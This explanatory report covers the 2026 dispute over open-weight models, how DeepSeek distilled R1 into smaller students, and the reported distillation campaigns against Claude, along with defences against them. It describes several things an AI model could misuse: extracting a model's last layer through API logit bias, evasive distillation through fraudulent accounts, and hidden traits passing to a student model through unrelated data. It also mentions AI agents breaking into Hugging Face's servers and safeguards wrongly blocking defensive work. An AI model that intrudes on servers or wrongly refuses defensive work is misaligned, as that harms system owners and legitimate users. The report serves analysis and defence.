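In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. Reports followed that some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter urging Washington not to prohibit open weights, reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. PPC Land reported 77 three days later, and Microsoft's page listed more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend although they mostly sell closed models; Anthropic did not sign.

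Much of the letter is about economics. A hospital or small company can adapt an open model without training one from scratch, paying frontier prices for simple tasks, or depending on a single supplier. Composer 2, for example, let Cursor compete with Anthropic and OpenAI while still buying models from both. The letter also argues that open models improve security. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and many outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. Closed models can also fail or be broken into, and relying on a few closed suppliers would expose everyone to the same failures.

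An incident that same month supports part of this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to use closed models in its investigation, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites the incident against Anthropic's position, arguing that the most instructive failure of the period involved no open weights.

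Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post published by the company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei denied ever having called for a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese weights would do little for safety, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. Such a ban would have applied to Composer 2 but would not have removed any other copy of Kimi K2.5.

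Amodei objects to open models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon with no way for anyone to monitor it. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also regards the argument about China as one about American policy rather than safety, because Anthropic sells to the American government and military.

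Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, many of the other signatories host them or build products on them, and Anthropic sells a closed alternative. The two sides agree on the main technical fact. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

The letter and Amodei disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and each uses examples from a field that supports its side. The letter's examples come mostly from computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. Amodei's main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both could be right about their own field, but a model that is good at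 both computer security and biology cannot be released for use in only one of them.

Amodei proposes to settle the question by testing. An open-weights model that refuses every dangerous request on the day of release may stop refusing after a few hundred steps of training. Testers would need to retrain the model themselves and measure what it can do without its safeguards before release, because the developer cannot take the weights back afterward.

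## DeepSeek-R1's student models and what distillation copies

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It also released six smaller student models, which it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's worked answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters and the smallest student has 1.5 billion. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training data and reports the students' scores and a comparison with a model that had no teacher. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and published its weights, whereas someone who distils a closed model can use only what the developer's API returns.

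### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A trainer who can read the teacher's probabilities for the next token can adjust the student's weights until the student gives similar ones. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(T‖S) = Σ T(v) × ln[T(v) / S(v)]

T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the text so far is "She poured the tea into a".

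| Next word | Teacher | Student | Teacher × ln(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| bucket | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.080 |

The total is 0.155. Training lowers this divergence by making small adjustments to the student's weights, as in pre-training. If the student's probabilities become 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to 0.053.

An ordinary training text would show the student only that the next word was "cup". The teacher's probabilities also show that "mug" would have been reasonable and "bucket" would not. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) similarly notes that a picture probably lies near the boundary between two labels if the teacher gives both a high probability.

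Trained networks often put nearly all the probability on one answer, which hides most of this extra information. To reveal more of it, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes dividing the model's raw scores (its logits) by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 2 would turn the teacher's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 into 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The student uses the same temperature during training. Training the student partly on the correct answers also helped, because a small model usually cannot match the teacher exactly and does better if it errs towards the correct answer.

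Comparing two models' probabilities token by token requires a common vocabulary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) could count only the tokens in both vocabularies when they paired models from different families in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

### Training on text, and grading the student's own

Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, or at most the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. They can still distil it by sending prompts, saving the answers and fine-tuning the student to predict each answer one token at a time. The loss at each position is −ln S(v), where v is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "cup", the loss in the example is 0.69, and training raises the probability of "cup" and lowers the probabilities of "mug" and "bucket".

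A single sample can understate the teacher's probability for "mug", but these errors average out. Over many samples the teacher writes "mug" a quarter of the time and "bucket" one time in twenty, so on average the student moves towards the same probabilities as it would with the full calculation. The copier needs more samples to do it this way.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes the usual way to distill reasoning models. The trainer picks questions whose answers a program can check, then collects the teacher's worked solutions. Often another closed model tidies the solutions' grammar and layout before the trainer fine-tunes the student on them.

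A student trained only on the teacher's text is never trained to continue its own, so an early mistake in use may lead to a context that none of the teacher's examples covered. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which the student writes the training text and the teacher grades it. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, the student continues a document from its first 64 tokens. The teacher computes its own probabilities at every position of that continuation, and the algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards them.

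They measured the gap with the divergence reversed:

D(S‖T) = Σ S(v) × ln[S(v) / T(v)]

Each term is now weighted by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. In the tea example, "bucket" adds 0.402 and "cup" subtracts 0.168, for a total of 0.234. The penalty therefore falls mainly on words to which the student assigns a high probability and the teacher a low one.

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute these, but an interface that returns only finished answers doesn't provide them. A variant from Thinking Machines Lab needs only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose at each position.

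### Six students from 800,000 examples

DeepSeek trained its student models on text sampled from R1, although it had R1's weights. It probably did this for convenience, because Qwen and Llama divide text into tokens differently from DeepSeek's own models.

DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each question several times, and kept only correct answers that were readable and did not mix languages. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came from the process and data used for an older model, DeepSeek-V3. The full set had 395,285 examples in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 in other subjects.

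The average example was 5,355 tokens long, so the whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported that creating it took 5,000 accelerator-hours, or $10,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. At the same rate, the reinforcement learning and data creation for R1 cost $294,000, excluding the DeepSeek-V3 base model. DeepSeek trained each student on the examples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

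The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right on a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, GPQA Diamond tests science at PhD level, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. The table includes OpenAI's GPT-4o as a model that does not reason at length before answering.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
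|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
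| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, and it reaches 91% of R1's AIME score and 87% of its scores on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The student needs far less memory than R1 but only a little less computation, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

The smaller students came closer to R1 on some benchmarks than on others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter of its score on LiveCodeBench. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. The 7-billion-parameter student scored slightly below GPT-4o on GPQA, although DeepSeek wrote that it beat GPT-4o "across the board".

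### Whether a student does better without a teacher

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without distillation. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made over 5 million attempts. It scored well below the distilled student on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, and nearly three points below it on MATH-500.

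DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheaper and works better for small models, but that improving on the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison excludes the cost of training the teacher.

Some later results differ. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several models on the same dataset using either distillation or reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning gave better results in almost all cases. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone. DeepSeek had also reported that reinforcement learning significantly improved its distilled students, but it released only the versions without it. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in models and data, including the 800,000 carefully filtered examples used to train DeepSeek's student.

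Accuracy on one attempt is also only part of what training changes. Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a hard problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts its chance of at least one success is over 99%. The chance stays at zero for a model that can never solve the problem. Results at high values of k therefore show whether a model can solve a problem at all.

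The same 2026 paper found that reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy more, while distillation raised pass@k more at high k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with its base model and with a version of that base trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning version solved only problems that the base model could already solve given enough attempts, while the distilled student also solved some that the base model could not.

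For someone copying a closed model, this makes the teacher most useful at the start. Its answers can help the student solve problems it couldn't solve before, and the copier can then use reinforcement learning to make the student reliable on them without querying the teacher again.

### How much the student has to know already

A long worked solution contains both facts and a method for solving the problem. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. Distillation reliably improved accuracy by passing on strong reasoning patterns, but it raised capability, meaning what the model could solve at all, only when the examples also contained knowledge the student lacked. When the examples passed on only the patterns, the student improved on the easier questions but got worse on the hardest ones, much as it did under reinforcement learning.

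Their results also weaken the claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model can do, since small models trained this way produced good answers that had not appeared in their output before training.

Copying the patterns seems to take few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a small number of a teacher's examples could improve a base model more than reinforcement learning applied directly to it. The distilled models used more logical connecting words and more human-sounding phrases. They also more often tried several approaches to a problem and tracked their own progress. A small set of examples can't contain much mathematics, so most of the mathematics these students used must already have been in their weights.

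DeepSeek's scores fit this reading. All six students were trained on the same 800,000 examples, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which started from a version Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, beat the slightly larger Llama by five points on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen also narrowly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama on AIME, though the Llama did better on the science questions. These comparisons are only suggestive because the students differ in both size and earlier training.

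The starting model also matters when there is no teacher. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Qwen later reached 22.3% through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary chat version. DeepSeek chose that model because Alibaba had released it before any reasoning model existed, so it could not have been trained on a reasoning model's worked solutions. A newer base model may have absorbed such solutions from the web, in which case part of its apparent ability would come from indirect distillation.

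### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to copy. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer containing anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named the cat as its favourite animal more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

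Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The change that makes the teacher prefer cats also slightly shifts its other outputs, including which numbers it writes. Training the student to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, and so towards a preference for cats. If the student started from different weights, the same numbers need not have anything to do with cats, and Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect in such pairs.

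Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with low-rank adapters of different sizes. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure was 50.4% with an adapter of rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a user's question. When they tested the rank-32 model without the system prompt used in training, the figure fell to 12.9%. They consider the effect too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably.

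Tang and colleagues did find it under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters, and also between models with different starting weights. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and measured how much stronger it was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
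| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually slight without one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same base, but that it can cross between models with different bases when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Tang and colleagues' models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than R1, so the percentages may not hold for large models.

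Some of the signal is just how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students trained on random numbers that matched only those frequencies still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. OLMo students trained the same way acquired 5% to 36%.

Someone who distils a rival's closed model rarely starts from the same base model, so hidden traits are less likely to transfer. The risk is greater when a developer retrains its own base on outputs from a descendant of that base, as DeepSeek did when it used the same 800,000 examples to train the final R1. The new model may then acquire an unwanted trait even if the developer removes every visible mention of it from the examples.

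### Recovering the weights themselves

The six students imitate R1's answers but contain none of its weights. An outsider would need the weights themselves to make a true copy. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the weights of commercial models through the public interfaces that customers use.

They went after the last layer. By the time a model is ready to choose a token, it has reduced the text so far to a list of h numbers, g. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix, W, to get a raw score for each token in the vocabulary:

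z = W × g

The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the largest LLaMA model, for example, W turns 8,192 numbers into 32,000 scores, so every list of scores is a combination of the same 8,192 columns of W, whatever the prompt. If someone collects scores for random prompts, each new list after the first 8,192 will be a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists collected before this happens is h, which indicates how large the model is. A standard decomposition of the collected scores then gives W itself, except that its columns are mixed by an unknown h × h matrix.

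The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned the scores for every token. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. The researchers used this to push four tokens at a time into the top five, read their log-probabilities relative to that of the token that was already most likely, and then subtracted the bias. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, getting all the scores for one prompt takes 25,000 queries in the simplest version of the method.

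The queries needed to extract the whole last layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and about $12 for babbage. The attack revealed for the first time that their values of h were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding h for two versions of the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo cost about $200 and $800. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not do it, and they kept the values of h secret at OpenAI's request. OpenAI had approved the experiment in advance and confirmed the results. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

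This was the first time anyone had extracted precise weights from a language model in commercial use, but one layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, W has 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because the functions between those layers are not simple multiplications and the outputs no longer combine as simply. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted.

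After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The attack had been about ten times cheaper when a customer could use logit bias and see log-probabilities in the same request, so the researchers suggested, among other defences, forbidding the combination. Such changes inconvenience the fairly few customers who rely on those settings, and they don't hinder distillation from ordinary answers.

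## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly using its model Claude to train their own. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly obtained the same kind of answers that Anthropic sells to its customers. They did not break into a server or take Claude's weights.

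OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, and the US government took up the matter in April. The accusers rely mainly on records of who sent which requests. These records can be good evidence that a company collected answers, but not of how much those answers improved its model.

### Accounts and exchanges

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts asked for |
|---|---|---|
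| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, and coordinating several tools |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the possible reasoning behind an answer Claude had already completed. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A trainer can use such grades as rewards for a student model's answers in reinforcement learning.

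Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that hold accounts in bulk. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request rarely looks suspicious. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as many honest customers might. Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, revealed the campaigns.

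Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that saw the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed of that switch is weaker evidence than the matches to named staff, because ordinary customers also rush to try new models. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them.

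OpenAI sent its accusation to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China on 12 February. In the memo, quoted by The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that disguised their origin. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately shortly after DeepSeek released R1. Google also reported a smaller case in February, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

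### The government's advisory

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies wrote that these six companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that the government had ordered it.

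The agencies list the American models that each company used, but some entries are hard to reconcile with release dates. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names, but GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original R1's performance.

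The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, mentions only one case involving Fable or the related Mythos models. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu tried to distill Fable, gave up and turned to an older Claude model. Anthropic published only a selection of cases, so the agencies could still be right about Moonshot.

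Anthropic's September figures are much larger than those it gave in February. According to Infobae, the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, peaking at almost 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July. Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the six companies the agencies named.

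### A rough estimate of scale

The amount of data these exchanges could supply can be compared with the 800,000 examples, about 4.3 billion tokens in all, that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Anthropic did not publish the average length of an exchange, so the table assumes that Claude wrote 1,000 tokens in each.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens from Claude | Multiple of the R1 set |
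|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 0.03 |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 0.8 |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 13 billion | 3 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 35 |

The figures in the last two columns depend heavily on the assumed answer length. If answers averaged 5,355 tokens, as R1's examples did, every figure would be more than five times as large. But a coding assistant exchanges many messages with the model during one task. If a task took 50 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make only 260,000 complete examples, before it discarded the failed ones.

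Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be useful for training a model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek's exchanges would supply about 14 times as many examples.

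The answers were also cheap compared with the model that produced them. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the 16 billion tokens in the February campaigns would cost $400,000, and Alibaba's 151 billion would cost about $3.8 million. Prompts would add to the bill, perhaps multiplying it several times in long coding sessions, while shared premium subscriptions would reduce it. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 cost about $5 billion to develop. The campaign estimates exclude the cost of the copier's base model and chips.

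### How much the rivals gained

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of those companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

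None of these people gave a measurement. A fair one would compare two versions of the same model, trained identically except that only one learned from Claude's answers. DeepSeek ran a similar test on a Qwen model, and the version trained on R1's answers did much better than the one trained without them. A large company with better base models and more computing power might gain less from a teacher model. Nobody outside Moonshot or Alibaba can run the test on those companies' models.

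The number of exchanges is a poor measure of distillation because some exchanges had other purposes. The agencies wrote that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its ordinary software work. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, according to Infobae. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded live requests from their own customers to Claude, and that Moonshot's customers believed Claude's answers came from Kimi. ThePrint reports that some of these conversations contained sensitive information, and that the companies allegedly used Claude's responses as training data.

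Dependence on distillation would be clearer if a developer's progress slowed when it lost access to other models' answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a possible example. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and an anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The source also expected new American limits on computing power to delay the model further. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

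In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defences against distillation to slow mainly the post-training behind intermediate releases, and limits on computing power to slow the pre-training of new flagship models. This fits the experiments in which R1's students relied heavily on knowledge already in their base models.

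### Replies and objections

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. VOA reports that Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the charges a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

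Chinese officials took a milder line in private. According to Reuters, when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

Distillation is standard practice. Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Stanford made Alpaca from OpenAI's answers in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, therefore separates authorised from adversarial distillation. The dispute is more about permission and deception than the technique, since Stanford did not open thousands of accounts under false names.

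American developers are in a weaker position to complain that others trained on their work without consent, because publishers and authors have sued several of them for doing the same with books and articles. A developer can answer that its customers agreed to a contract, whereas someone who put an article on the open web usually had no agreement with the companies that collected it. That answer helps in a contract dispute but is unlikely to satisfy an author who never had the chance to refuse.

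Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible when a copier collects only coding or mathematics examples, which would contain few refusals. But a Chinese developer can add its own safeguards, and anyone can retrain a model with released weights to remove them, whether or not its developer used distillation.

### Checking customers and watching traffic

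Identity checks are the simplest defence. Anthropic has tightened them in its programmes for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which resellers abused most often. But fake documents defeat many checks, and Lawfare reports that intermediaries also recruit people in low-income countries to complete verification in person. Resellers also serve students, professors and hobbyists in China who want to use Claude, and this demand is enough to keep them in business even if every AI company stops buying. Stricter checks also burden honest applicants, especially students and small firms with little paperwork.

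Developers can also look for distillation in their traffic. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the agencies' warning signs, such as accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, and shares its findings with other developers and cloud companies. Sharing matters because a copier can spread its requests across several providers so that each receives only a small share.

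The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use. Even at that rate, many flagged accounts could be innocent if distillers are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and the classifier catches 900 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the 999,000 honest accounts, so more than half of the flagged accounts are innocent. The real share may be lower, because Anthropic gave 0.1% as an upper limit. What happens to a flagged account matters as much as the error rate. A request for more identification is a nuisance, while a ban could stop a small company's product from working.

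### Making the answers less useful for training

A developer can hide the model's reasoning and show customers only the answer, or a short summary of how the model reached it. A student model then has no long worked solution to imitate, but customers can no longer check the reasoning for mistakes. Infobae reported in October 2026 that a flaw had let outsiders recover reasoning that Anthropic meant to protect.

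Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company described its evidence as early, and it was assessing its own defences. Its count would also omit any extraction it failed to detect.

A reduction of 90% to 99% may still leave enough tokens to train on. If Alibaba's campaign had yielded 151 billion useful tokens, between 1.5 and 15 billion would remain, and DeepSeek trained all six of its distilled R1 models on 4.3 billion. The copier would have to choose its prompts more carefully and spend longer collecting that many tokens. The delay would help a developer whose model may lead the field for only a few months.

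Another approach is to mark the answers so that a student trained on them carries the mark too. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. A reader notices nothing. A student learns to reproduce the teacher's choices, so it may pick up a faint version of the same preference. The developer can test a suspect model by counting how often it picks tokens from the favoured half. If that share is p in a text of n tokens, the distance from chance, in standard deviations, is roughly

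z = 2(p − 0.5)√n

Suppose the student picks favoured tokens 51% of the time. The z-score is 0.6 over 1,000 tokens, which could easily be luck, but 6.3 over 100,000 tokens, which luck would almost never produce. A developer with access to the suspect model can easily generate that much text.

Such a mark could confirm that a model was trained on Claude's answers, which account records cannot do. It could not show how much the model had gained, and it would not stop anyone from using the model. Copiers can also have another model rewrite the answers first, which would probably weaken the mark. Infobae reports that Zhipu "cleaned" Claude's reasoning before training on it. A positive result would also need careful interpretation, because people post Claude's answers online and a developer could collect marked text there without opening an account.

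The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more aggressive measure, which is to give suspected distillers altered answers that are meant to be poor training data for a student model. According to Help Net Security, a developer can shorten the reasoning, reach correct answers by inconsistent routes, vary the style, or quietly send the requests to a weaker model.

The agencies wrote that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that defences against distillation tend to fail once the copier adds reinforcement learning. Rewarding the student model for correct results in this way can repair some of the harm done by poor examples, at least in mathematics and programming.

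The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected by the developer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The agencies want developers to inform legitimate researchers, but other customers would have no such protection. People without an account with the developer could also be harmed, for example if Moonshot forwards a customer's question to Claude and passes on a reply that Anthropic has degraded. Openly refusing a request or closing an account is less effective as a trap, but it doesn't leave anyone relying on an answer that the developer has deliberately made worse.

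### Contracts, trade secrets and sanctions

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters notes. OpenAI's terms of service restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission to do so. A developer can sue a customer who breaks these terms or close the customer's account. But the customer may be a reseller using a false name, and a company in China that bought the outputs from that reseller may never have accepted the terms. Even if the developer won in court, the judgment would be hard to enforce against a firm with few assets in the United States.

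Copyright offers little help because American law protects works by human authors, so a model's answers may have no copyright. Trade-secret law may fit better. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It counts misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, as an improper way to obtain a secret. An answer that any customer can buy is hard to call a secret, but hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate. A network of false accounts also looks more like misrepresentation than reverse engineering. A developer would still have to show a court who collected the material, so the attribution evidence that Anthropic has kept private would become central.

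The American government has so far relied mostly on warnings and sharing information. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, published a memo accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The White House planned to share what it knew with AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. The State Department then sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. TechRadar reports that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

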